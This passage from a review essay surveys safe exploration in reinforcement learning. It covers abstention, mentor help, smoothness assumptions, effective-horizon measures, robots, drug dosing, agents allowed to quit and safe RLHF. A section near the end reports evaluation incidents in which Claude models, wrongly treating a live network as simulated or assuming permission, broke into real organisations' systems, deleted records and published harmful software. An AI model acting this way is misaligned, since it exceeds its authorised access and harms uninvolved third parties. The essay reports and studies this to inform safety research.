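Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It abstains whenever an input is further away than ln T, where T is the number of rounds. It divides the inputs within this radius into small bins and follows the policy in each bin until it has good evidence that the average reward there is negative. After that, it always abstains in that bin.

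Inside the radius, the algorithm is therefore optimistic and makes mistakes on purpose, but smoothness limits the size of each one. With 10,000 rounds, L = 1 and inputs that vary in one dimension, the radius is 9.2, so a single attempt can lose at most about 9.3. The algorithm must then learn about roughly 400 bins. With two dimensions, it must learn about roughly 27,000, which is more than the number of rounds, so the method is practical only for very simple inputs.

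The regret bound is the sum of two terms. The first is of order T^((n+1)/(n+2)) in n dimensions, up to logarithmic factors, and the second is T times the probability that an input falls outside the radius. The sum grows more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs, but not in the second theorem, because the inputs there move further away as T grows.

Liaw and Plaut ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds with one-dimensional inputs, drawn from either a normal distribution or a Cauchy distribution, in which extreme values are common. When the policy worked everywhere, both their cautious algorithm and a version of UCB did well with either distribution. When the reward was 1 minus the distance, the cautious algorithm still did well with both, but UCB did well only with normal inputs and failed badly with Cauchy inputs. In 500,000 rounds, the most extreme Cauchy input is typically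 at a distance of around 300,000, and one attempt there can wipe out most of the reward that a whole run could earn. Ordinary exploration therefore failed only when extreme inputs were common and the policy did badly on them.

The model has no traps, however. Any single loss becomes affordable if the run is long enough, which is not true of a death.

Abstaining can also help agents that have no explicit measure of distance. Plaut describes a 2025 experiment in which Bonagiri and colleagues tested 12 language models on 144 simulated software-tool tasks. Telling the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harmful consequences raised their average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The experiment didn't test whether a general reminder to be careful would have worked as well.

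### Asking someone who knows

A mentor can show the agent what to do in an unfamiliar state, so the agent doesn't have to take the first risk itself. But *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that the agent also needs a way to decide when to ask.

Plaut and colleagues base this decision on similarity. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment, which may contain traps, never resets and may have infinitely many states. At any step, the agent can ask a mentor what action the mentor would take. They assume *local generalization*, meaning that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, though less reliably the more the states differ. The agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm, but asks for help when the current state is unlike those it has asked about before.

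They prove that the agent's average regret and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor both go to zero. Regret is the difference between the agent's total reward and the mentor's when both start from the same state, so an agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven has very high regret. They first show that the agent avoids catastrophe, and then that any algorithm guaranteed to do so in *every* environment of this kind must also earn nearly as much as the mentor.

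The agent isn't guaranteed to outperform its mentor, so a timid mentor can produce a timid agent. Kosoy showed in 2019 that, in environments with finitely many states, an agent can outperform a mentor that takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. Learning is also slow when states have many dimensions. The regret bound grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for T steps and n dimensions, so with ten dimensions the average regret after a million steps could still be about half its starting value, ignoring constants.

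The hardest assumption to meet is that the agent can measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic. In one experiment he describes, an agent learned a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand over to a mentor when it detected something unusual. Several sophisticated detectors worked no better than handing over at random, perhaps because moving a small yellow object barely changes the picture. The new situation was familiar by a crude measure of distance, even though it required different behaviour.

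### Who supplies L?

Most of these guarantees assume that L is known, and overestimating it has very different effects from underestimating it. Suppose the dial's margin is 0.4 at zero and falls steadily by 1 per unit, so every setting above 0.4 is unsafe. The table shows what happens under different assumed values of L when measurements are exact.

| Assumed L | Certified after one test | Tests needed to certify 95% of the safe range |
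|---|---|---|
| 10 | up to 0.04 | 29 |
| 2 | up to 0.2 | 5 |
| 1 (correct) | up to 0.4 | 1 |
| 0.5 | up to 0.8, half of it unsafe | – |

A value that is too high wastes time, but if it is too low, the agent will certify unsafe actions as safe and get no warning before it tries one.

The agent cannot safely learn L from its own tests, because these only show how steeply risk changes in the region it has already explored. Risk could rise sharply just outside that region and, as in Heaven or Hell, the agent's data would be the same whether or not it did. Information about L must therefore come from physics, from experience elsewhere, or from observing dangerous places at a distance. In the Mars simulation with GoOSE, the agent tuned its terrain model with 1,000 measurements from random points on each map. In reality, these could come from satellite images.

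The published experiments show little about what happens when L is wrong. Turchetta and colleagues say that L is hard to estimate in practice, so their experiments leave it out and rely on the Gaussian process's confidence intervals. Their method still assumes smoothness, but through the Gaussian process instead of L. The ColSafe-MDP experiments used L = 0.08 both on an artificial grid and in the Martian crater. If distance is measured in squares, this value assumes that the ground takes at least about seven squares to go from flat to the 29° limit. A sharp crater rim could easily break that assumption.

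### Danger without warning

For some dangers, no finite L is correct. Plaut's example is spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, treating size as an ordinary distance would be misleading. He suggests that a better description would place the two spots far apart. That seems right, but whoever designs the description must already know about the jump or have data from both sides of it.

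Plaut also raises the problem of close calls, actions that do no lasting damage but are clearly dangerous in hindsight. A driver who misses another car by a few centimetres learns a great deal from it, but an agent that records only damage learns nothing, because the damage is zero, as it would be with ten metres to spare. Smoothness describes this case poorly, since a near miss and a crash are almost identical situations with completely different consequences. He leaves open how to model what the driver learns.

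An agent may be able to judge an untried action partly by measuring a quantity that changes before damage occurs. The distance to the nearest car shrinks gradually before a crash, so an agent with a limit on that distance can use the m/L certificate and stop in time. The rovers measure slope instead of counting falls, and the graded hazards in CRAX provide a similar early warning. This works only if someone knows which quantity to measure and the agent can observe it. A robot that crosses a minefield without a metal detector may pass within a centimetre of a mine and record the same data as it would on an empty field.

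## Which measurable properties predict easy exploration?

Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no safety limit, shows a similar gap between worst-case theory and practice. In the worst case, an algorithm that explores by acting randomly needs an impossibly large number of attempts, yet such algorithms often learn video games within a few million steps. To explain this, researchers have developed measures of how hard a problem is to learn, and some of them predict real performance quite well. These are the closest precedent for a measure of how hard a problem is to explore safely.

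### The combination lock

In a combination lock, one sequence of H actions earns a reward of 1 and every other sequence earns nothing. If there are A actions at each step, there are A^H sequences, and a wrong attempt gives no hint about the right one. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, use this example to prove that for every algorithm, there is a deterministic problem in which it needs about A^H/2 episodes to have an even chance of finding the best policy. With four actions, this worst-case bound is about 524,000 episodes for a 10-step lock and 550 billion for a 20-step one.

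The bound assumes that different sequences lead to different states. If every wrong action leads to the same dead end, a 20-step lock has only 21 states in which the agent acts. An optimistic algorithm then needs at most 84 episodes, one for each action in each state. An algorithm that acts randomly still needs hundreds of billions, because it hardly ever gets past the first few steps. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) argues for this reason that reliably efficient learning needs "deep exploration" and not just occasional random actions. But PPO and most other popular algorithms explore randomly, so their success needs another explanation.

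### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues found one such property by studying the policy that always acts at random. Its value for an action is the expected reward from taking that action once and acting randomly from then on. Acting randomly usually works badly, but the action with the highest value can still be the best one. In a corridor with a goal at one end, an agent that moves at random is more likely to reach the goal in time if it starts nearby, so stepping towards the goal has the higher value. *Random Policy Enables In-Context Reinforcement Learning within Trust Horizons* (2024) proves this ordering for a line of five squares with a single goal.

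*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. It applies to problems without randomness in which every action opens a new branch and the only reward is for success at the end, as when a language model writes out a solution to a maths exercise. In these problems, the random policy's value is proportional to the chance that a random continuation succeeds. This value is above zero exactly when success is still possible, so an agent that always picks the highest-valued action never enters a branch where success is impossible if it has an alternative.

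The combination lock meets all these conditions, so they are not enough to make learning easy. In the 20-step lock, the correct first action has a value of one in 4^19, or about one in 270 billion, and the others have a value of zero. These values identify the correct action, but an agent would need hundreds of billions of random attempts to see the difference. A useful measure must therefore include how many attempts it takes to estimate the values well enough.

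Laidlaw and colleagues built such a measure from a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the episode, GORP tries every sequence of the next k actions. It follows each sequence with random actions until the episode ends, repeats this m times and averages the total reward. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step. This takes H²·A^k·m steps of experience in total.

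The *effective horizon*, E, is the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding the best policy. GORP then needs H²·A^E steps, so its cost is exponential in E and not in the full length of the episode. Some examples show what makes E large or small:

- In the combination lock, E is about as large as H, so the measure gives no improvement on the worst case.
- Suppose a path has 20 steps, and at each step one of four actions continues along it and earns 1, while the other three leave it for good and earn nothing. One attempt per action is enough to find the right one, so E is 1, and GORP needs only 80 episodes.
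- If the agent receives all the path's rewards at the end, E stays small, because GORP's random attempts always run to the end of the episode.
- In the first 50 steps of the video game Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, E is at most 10.2. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, while the worst-case bound is about 10²⁵. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

The random policy's values can also favour the worse action. Suppose an agent can stay on a river bank for a reward of 1, or cross a narrow bridge for a reward of 10. Crossing takes ten correct actions, and at each step a random action has an even chance of making the agent fall into the water. After one correct action, the chance of crossing at random is 1 in 512, so stepping onto the bridge has a value of only 0.02 and the agent stays on the bank. It has to try sequences of seven actions before the bridge's value, now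 1.25, exceeds the bank's.

### Testing the measure on 155 problems

Computing E exactly requires a complete list of a problem's states and the result of every action in each. Laidlaw and colleagues compiled such lists for 155 deterministic problems and called the collection BRIDGE. It has 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, and 33 small grid worlds. The problems have from tens to tens of millions of states, and episodes last 10 to 200 steps.

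In 104 of the 155 problems, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 problems (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%). One plausible reason is that PPO starts out acting almost randomly, so its first updates favour the actions that work best when followed by random behaviour.

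Laidlaw and colleagues then compared several bounds with the number of steps PPO and DQN needed. DQN is another standard algorithm, which learns a value for each action. One of the older bounds uses the time a random explorer needs to try every action in every state. Another uses a *planning window*, the number of steps an agent must look ahead if it ignores all later rewards. The correlations below compare rankings of difficulty for the problems each algorithm solved.

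| Bound based on | Correlation with PPO | Correlation with DQN | Typical error for PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | factor of 72 billion |
| Random coverage of all states | 0.35 | 0.27 | factor of 6.3 million |
| Planning window | 0.69 | 0.58 | factor of 110,000 |
| Optimistic exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | factor of 20 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | factor of 31 |

A correlation of 0.81 is high for this purpose, since the results of PPO and DQN correlated with each other at only 0.77. The effective horizon also correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed at all for 86% of the problems, compared with 61% for always guessing that it would.

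The effective horizon was less accurate at predicting how a change in rewards would affect learning time. Designers sometimes add intermediate rewards to guide an agent, and Laidlaw and colleagues tested 77 variants of the grid worlds with such rewards. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in learning time was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The effective horizon is also hard to compute for a new problem, because it requires the full list of states.

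### Adding randomness

Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) followed up with *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, in which they gave every BRIDGE problem a 25% chance at each step of repeating the agent's previous action. GORP learns a fixed list of actions, which no longer works when the same actions can lead to different states. They replaced it with SQIRL, which also explores randomly but trains a neural network to estimate values in states it may never see twice.

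In more than half of the noisy problems, always choosing the action with the highest value under the random policy still achieved at least 95% of the best possible reward. PPO solved 96 of the 155 problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed. Among problems that both SQIRL and PPO solved, the correlation between their learning times was 0.83.

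That figure compares two algorithms, so it does not test a bound computed in advance. The researchers also searched for the best k and m for SQIRL in each problem. Still, SQIRL is simple enough to analyse, and it succeeds and fails on much the same problems as PPO. This makes it more likely that both succeed for the same reason.

### Older measures, and a less encouraging test

*Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (Conserva and Rauber, 2022) divides the older measures by the type of difficulty they capture. *Visitation complexity* is the difficulty of reaching all the states, and *estimation complexity* is the difficulty of working out the best policy from the data. The diameter captures visitation complexity because it depends on travel times, but it ignores rewards. For estimation complexity, theorists often sum 1/gap over all suboptimal actions, as in UCB's regret bound. Another measure,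 the *environmental value norm*, is the largest standard deviation, over all actions, of the next state's value.

Conserva and Rauber compared these three measures with the regret of a carefully tuned agent in a grid world. In one test, they raised the chance that the environment would replace the agent's action with a random one, which made it harder for the agent to reach a particular state but also made its choices matter less. The diameter rose faster than the regret, while the value norm fell. In larger grids, the diameter rose more slowly than the regret. None of the three measures captured both difficulties.

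They also object that the measures ignore the agent's objective. An agent that must keep regret low has to avoid bad states while it learns, but one that only needs a good final policy can visit them without penalty. The same problem can therefore be hard for one and easy for the other. Zero violation and safety at convergence differ in nearly the same way, so a single measure is unlikely to cover both of them either.

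Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, later tested the effective horizon together with the diameter and the reward gaps. They trained DQN on many versions of four environments: simple grids, frozen lakes with penalties, and the games Freeway and Breakout. The agent saw either an image or a list of numbers describing the state. They then fitted a linear formula that predicted DQN's regret from the three measures, the type of environment and the type of observation.

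The formula explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate formulas explained about 60% when the agent saw numbers and 30% when it saw images. The measures can't reflect this difference because the underlying problem is the same in both cases. The share explained by formulas for single environments ranged from 96% for frozen lakes to 42% for simple grids. In simple grids, the diameter mattered but didn't capture the large effect of penalties.

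Predicting regret with a linear formula in four environments is a different test from ranking the BRIDGE problems, so this result doesn't refute the earlier one. But it suggests that a measure that works on one collection of problems may fail on another. It is also consistent with CRAX's poor results on camera images.

Other measures built on random behaviour have failed simpler tests. *Policy information capacity* measures how much a neural network's randomly chosen weights reveal about the reward it will earn. A high score should mean an easy task, because the agent's behaviour then has a large effect on its reward. Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, applied it to simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. It wrongly rated a two-joint arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm. A related measure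 wrongly rated tasks as easier when the arm was rewarded only at the target than when it was rewarded for getting closer.

### When varied cases do the exploring

In some bandit problems, the learner hardly needs to explore. A *greedy* algorithm always picks the arm with the highest estimated reward and never tries another just to learn about it. This can leave it stuck on a worse arm. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5, arm B gives 1 with probability 0.7, and both otherwise give 0. The learner tries each once. With probability 0.15, A gives 1 and B gives 0. B's average is then 0 and A's will always stay above 0, so the learner never tries B again.

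In a *contextual* bandit, the learner sees some information about each case before it chooses, such as a patient's age and test results. An arm that looks worse for one patient may look better for the next, so a greedy learner ends up trying both. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, prove that this is enough for two arms if the contexts are varied enough. They assume that each arm's expected reward is a weighted sum of the context's features, with unknown weights, and that cases arrive independently. Their condition, *covariate diversity*, requires some λ₀ > 0 such that for every vector u,

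*smallest eigenvalue of E[X·Xᵀ·1{Xᵀu ≥ 0}] ≥ λ₀*

Here X is the context, and the indicator 1{…} keeps only the contexts on one side of a plane through the origin. The condition requires the contexts on each side of every such plane to vary in every direction. It holds, for example, if each feature is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

A greedy learner with two arms divides the contexts with this kind of plane and uses one arm on each side. Even if its estimates are wrong, both arms keep getting varied contexts, so the estimates improve. Under a standard condition that limits how often the two arms have nearly equal expected rewards, regret grows only as log T, which is the best possible rate.

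*A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) studies a setting where an adversary chooses the contexts and a little random noise is then added to them. If all arms share the same weights, the greedy algorithm needs no initial data, and its regret grows roughly like √T/σ², where σ is the size of the noise. If each arm has its own weights, the learner first needs some observations of every arm. Kannan and colleagues prove that these observations are necessary, though the number needed doesn't depend on T. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that when noise makes the contexts diverse in this way, the greedy algorithm's average regret grows at nearly the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

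These results seem relevant to practice. Bastani and colleagues cite a comparison by Bietti and colleagues in which the greedy algorithm had lower regret than a wide range of exploring algorithms on more than 400 of 524 datasets.

The learner can also check for diversity as it goes. Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First algorithm starts greedily and switches to a standard exploring algorithm if any arm isn't getting varied enough data. They suggest that a decision-maker could instead drop that arm, which may be the better choice if the arm is a drug with worrying early results.

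Both papers present avoiding exploration as an ethical advantage, because a doctor who explores gives some patients a treatment that looks worse for the sake of future patients. A greedy doctor gives each patient the treatment that currently looks best, but that estimate can be wrong, and the patients who receive a drug early still bear the risk.

Covariate diversity also excludes an important danger, an arm that is worse for everyone, because it implies that each arm is at least as good as the other for some fixed share of cases. A treatment that harms every patient violates the condition if its reward reflects the harm. If the reward doesn't include the harm, the greedy learner will keep giving the treatment to the patients for whom its reward looks highest.

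### Easy to learn, dangerous to explore

None of these measures captures how much harm the exploration does. GORP needs 80 episodes to learn the 20-step path, and it leaves the path in about 79 of them. This is harmless if the path is a line painted on a floor, but if it is a mountain ridge, the agent falls about 79 times. The rewards and transitions are the same in both cases, so both have an effective horizon of 1, the lowest possible value.

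Heaven or Hell also has an effective horizon of 1 if it resets after each episode, because trying each action once is enough to solve it. Without resets, no algorithm can guarantee a good result. The effective horizon can't reflect this difference, because GORP has to return to the start thousands of times in most problems. Conversely, a 20-step combination lock is practically impossible to open by random exploration, but trying is completely safe if a wrong combination does nothing.

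When an accident reduces the agent's reward, as on the bridge, the danger may increase the effective horizon or leave it unchanged. The effect doesn't depend on how bad the accident is for anyone else. A low effective horizon therefore isn't evidence that an unmodified algorithm will explore safely.

### What a safety counterpart would have to measure

The simplest counterpart would be the number of exploratory episodes multiplied by the average harm in each. For the path, this is 80 episodes with about 0.98 falls each, or about 78 falls. BRIDGE records only rewards and transitions, so someone would have to add a measure of harm before calculating it there. The average would also have to cover the states where exploration takes place.

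An average is not enough if some mistakes are permanent. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a state *viable* if the agent can still avoid failure forever, like the states in a perfect filter's safe set. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (2019) proposes measuring what fraction of the available actions keep the agent viable. If 90% of actions keep it viable at every step, an agent that acts randomly has a 0.5% chance of still being viable after 50 steps. If 99.9% do, its chance is 95%.

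The measure would also need to reflect how much the agent learns before harm occurs. Early warnings and large cost gaps reduce the number of harmful trials the agent needs, and slack limits how often it may run one.

A measure of how easy exploration is should depend on the exploring policy as well as the problem. The effective horizon can already do this because GORP can follow a pre-trained policy instead of acting randomly. Laidlaw and colleagues used this version to predict how much pre-training would help PPO. A measure for safe exploration could use a cautious policy in the same way, and that policy might learn slowly on the mountain ridge but rarely fall.

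Such a measure would be hard to obtain where it matters most because, as with L, the agent can't safely estimate it from its own trials. *A Learnable Safety Measure* has the agent estimate the measure while it learns, which carries some of this risk. The method significantly reduced the number of failures, but without assumptions about the system, it can't guarantee safety until the estimate converges.

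## Do the helpful conditions hold outside benchmarks?

The standard benchmarks reset after every episode, so they can't show whether a system can recover from its mistakes in real use. The table gives rough answers for robots, medical dosing and language-model agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools.

| | Robots | Medical dosing | Language-model agents |
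|---|---|---|---|
| Can mistakes be undone? | Usually for small, sturdy robots, much less for large ones | Mild side effects pass, but death is permanent | A deleted file may have a backup, but a payment may be final |
| Does reward penalise harm? | Mostly when designers add a penalty | Not if it measures only the benefit | Not if it measures only task success |
| Is there a safe fallback with slack? | Sometimes, such as an existing controller | "No treatment" may have no slack | Quitting, if it works and leaves nothing half-done |
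| Does risk rise gradually? | Yes, but a fall may take under a second | Often across many patients, less so for one | Often not, since one wrong address can be enough |

"Undone" should include repairs. Plaut writes of "irreparable" rather than "irreversible" errors, because people can adequately repair some damage that they can't reverse.

### Robots that can and cannot afford to fall

*The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical version of Ant, the simulated four-legged robot. It weighs 1.2 kg, and researchers can 3D-print a new leg when one breaks. The reward measures only progress in the current direction, without the simulated Ant's bonus for staying upright or its penalty for large movements. When the robot leaves a marked circle, the rewarded direction turns back towards the centre, so people need to carry it back less often. Two very different algorithms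 with no safety mechanism each learned to walk competently from scratch in about an hour.

This is good evidence that an unmodified algorithm can explore easily on a real machine. The reward doesn't discourage damage, but the machine's design keeps the cost of damage low. A version with plastic gears costs about $500 instead of $2,200 but is more prone to wear and overheating, so the same exploration would probably damage it more.

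Large humanoid robots are a much harder case. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *SafeFall* that a single uncontrolled fall can ruin a robot weighing 30 to 80 kg. They trained one network to detect falls that the robot can no longer prevent, and a separate policy to take over and land with as little damage as possible. Compared with unprotected falls, the system reduced peak contact forces by 68% and prevented 99% of collisions involving fragile parts.

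The landing policy's reward penalises impacts to the head and hands 1,000 times as heavily as impacts to the shins and shoulders. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) adds penalties for collisions and sudden changes in momentum. In both cases, the designers wrote the penalties for harm into the reward, and the robots practised falling in simulation.

Meng and colleagues say that the change from recoverable imbalance to a certain fall is gradual, which made it hard to label examples for the detector. They labelled the first two-thirds of each simulated fall as safe and the last 100 milliseconds before impact as falling, and ignored the part in between. That may be enough time to protect the head, but by then the robot can't stay upright. Gradual risk therefore helps a learner only if the warning comes early enough to act on.

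Some robots do have a safe policy to fall back on. SOOPER's race car stayed within its cost limit throughout learning, even when its cautious policy came from about ten minutes of recorded driving. *SafeExplorer* reduced falls during training by handing over to a recovery controller, but only in simulation. It also needs a hand-designed safe region, and its recovery controller can fail.

A count of trials or violations also leaves out the help a robot received. A robot that learned without falling, for example, may have had a person ready to catch it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that two robots with the same number of trials may need different amounts of human intervention and lose access to different states. It recommends recording human resets, fallback behaviour and any actions that a safeguard blocked.

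### When "no treatment" has no slack

In a drug trial, the learner starts again with each new patient, so it can face a bandit problem without traps even when a dose permanently harms a patient. If a higher dose increases both the benefit and the side effects, an algorithm that considers only the benefit will keep choosing doses that are too high, just as UCB keeps choosing arm C.

Gangrade and colleagues argue that slightly exceeding the risk limit leads to only slightly more adverse effects overall. This argument is stronger for mild side effects than for deaths. An unusual patient may also react badly to a dose that is safe for almost everyone.

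Giving no treatment looks like an obvious safe fallback, and it may indeed be within the limit. But methods that guarantee zero violation also need slack, and Gangrade and colleagues show why there may be none. Suppose each milligram of drug 1 requires at least 2 mg of drug 2 to control its side effects. With doses x₁ and x₂, the limit is

*2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0*

With no treatment, both doses are zero, so the left side is 0 and there is no slack. If doctors who don't yet know the right ratio give 1 mg of each drug, the left side is 1 and the dose breaks the limit. Without slack, mixing a risky treatment with no treatment doesn't help either.

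Drug 2 alone would have slack under this limit. But the doctors would have to know in advance that it counteracts drug 1, and it may have side effects of its own. Gangrade and colleagues object that researchers studying pessimistic methods assume a known safe action and its slack without accounting for what it takes to find them. If the doctors learned this from earlier trials, the patients in those trials bore some of the risk.

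The DOSS algorithm does not need a known safe dose, but its simulation results give little indication of how many patients it would harm in a real trial.

### Giving language models a way to quit

Whether a language-model agent can recover from a mistake depends on the tool it is using. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note. The note contains two addresses, which may look equally plausible, and if the agent picks the wrong one, the Bitcoin cannot be recovered.

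Their experiment used 144 simulated tasks with 36 sets of tools, including banking, medical records and home security. The users meant no harm, but their instructions left out something important. Each of the 12 models tried the tasks with an ordinary prompt, one that allowed it to quit, and one that specified when it must quit. The last prompt required the model to quit if it couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information to act safely, but prohibited quitting if it could take a safe action or gather information safely first.

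A language model simulated the tools and scored the results. A safety score of 3 means almost no risk, and 0 means severe harm was likely. The scoring guide describes mild harm as often reversible and severe harm as often irreversible. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the one with instructions on when to quit.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
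| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |
| Average of all 12 | 0.78 → 1.18 | 1.00 → 0.97 | 25% |

Allowing the models to quit raised average safety by 0.17, compared with 0.40 for telling them when to quit. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a strong tendency to complete the task. In the Bitcoin example, the agent that was only allowed to quit noticed two addresses and sent the money to the first one anyway.

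The improvement was large for a change of a few sentences, but the average safety score was still low. A score of 1 means mild harm was likely or severe harm was possible. The models also differed widely. The three Llama models almost never quit, and GPT-4o lost much more helpfulness than most.

Helpfulness fell only slightly overall, but it may fall further in ordinary work. The tasks were designed to contain a dangerous ambiguity, so quitting was often sensible, and helpfulness was already low. An agent that quit 72% of everyday tasks would be of little use. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one benchmark and that quitting is a crude response when an agent could ask a clarifying question. Qwen3-32B simulated the tools and judged the results, and it was also one of the models tested. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

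### Staying within the limit while learning from people

The agents in that experiment did not learn from their mistakes, but language models also explore during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's responses, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Developers can set a limit on harmfulness, but with the usual primal-dual methods, the model may exceed it many times during training.

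Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Every version of the model that produces responses during training must stay within the limit, including slightly altered versions used only to collect feedback. The limit applies to a version's expected score, so an individual response can still be harmful.

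Their method, ZO-LBPG, adds the logarithm of the safety margin to the objective. The logarithm falls without limit as the margin approaches zero, so it pushes the model away from the safety limit. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Evaluators judge whether the current model's responses are acceptable. The method uses their answers to make a pessimistic estimate of the margin.
2. The method alters the model slightly in many random directions, and evaluators compare the altered models' responses with the original's. This gives an estimate of which changes make the model more helpful and which use up the margin.
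3. The method updates the model by a small enough step to use up at most half of the margin. If the margin is 0.4, the next version has at least 0.2 left.

The paper proves that, with high probability, every version stays within the limit. The proof assumes that:

- the developers know a starting model with some margin below every limit
- the model's behaviour changes smoothly with its parameters, at a rate with a known bound
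- the method knows how the probability of each human answer depends on the true quality of the responses
- the original and altered models can use the same random numbers, which makes their responses easier to compare
- close to the limits, some change to the model always increases every margin that is nearly used up.

The proof therefore requires both smooth risk and a known safe policy with slack. The assumption about human answers may be the hardest to meet. If all the evaluators overlook the same kind of harm, an unsafe model will look safe, and more judgements won't correct the error. The method may also need very many judgements. The bound on the number needed to get within roughly ε of the best policy grows at least like 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the bound by at least 256.

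In a small artificial problem, ZO-LBPG never broke a limit, while about two-thirds of the versions produced by a primal-dual method did. In the other test, on a language model with three billion parameters, training without a safety limit quickly made the model more helpful but pushed its safety margin to about −0.9, so the reward didn't penalise harm enough. The primal-dual method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94, but 43.5% of its versions broke the limit. ZO-LBPG reached 2.74 with no estimated violations in three runs.

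That test adjusted only eight numbers in the model, and software simulated the human judges. The result shows that the method can work, but not that it would be practical for training a large model with real people.

### A simulation connected to the real world

Developers often test language-model agents in simulations so that mistakes have no lasting effects. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases where this protection failed. Anthropic had asked its Claude models to find a hidden piece of information in a simulated network. The models were told that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open, and they broke into real organisations' systems.

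Neither Anthropic nor the outside company that built the tests knew about the error. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed the intrusions either. In September 2026, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, which its first search of about 141,000 test runs had missed.

In these tests, the models tried actions without full information about the effects, although they weren't being trained. One model deleted records belonging to a real company, and another published harmful software that 15 real systems installed. The developers had assumed that any damage would disappear when the test ended.

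Unlike the agent in Heaven or Hell, these models had plenty of warning. In its written reasoning, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger evidence, it stopped only once that evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It took some action against the target in about 69% of replays. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23%, and a forceful instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

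In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The September assessment also attributes them to biased reasoning and recklessness in the models. It suggests that training mostly in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would be a serious weakness of learning where mistakes are harmless, because the agent could carry its habits into places where mistakes do harm. But Anthropic found no single cause, and milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

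Anthropic has since expanded training that includes impossible tasks, on which the model earns a reward only for accepting failure. A version of Mythos 5 with more training of this general kind scored about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the result is weak evidence about how they would behave on real systems.

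Better isolation would have prevented the four incidents, but some tests require a real internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

In the January incident, the fallback failed too. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could no longer complete its task after accidentally making its target unreachable. It tried to abort, but another configuration error kept the test running. It tried to give up seven more times, and it also broke into someone else's system. An instruction to quit, like the one Bonagiri and colleagues tested, would not have fixed this, because the model had already tried to stop.

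## How could the explanations be tested?

Exploration may be safe because mistakes can be undone, unsafe behaviour earns less reward, unsafe actions are clearly over the limit, the agent knows a safe policy with slack, or risk rises gradually. Existing results can't separate these explanations, since most benchmark tasks meet several of these conditions at once. To test each explanation, researchers would have to change its condition, hold the other four fixed, and see whether the agent becomes less safe.

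Nobody seems to have published an experiment that tests these explanations. Two possible designs are a study of tiny artificial environments and a test of predictions on existing benchmarks. Both are proposals, although many of their parts have been published.

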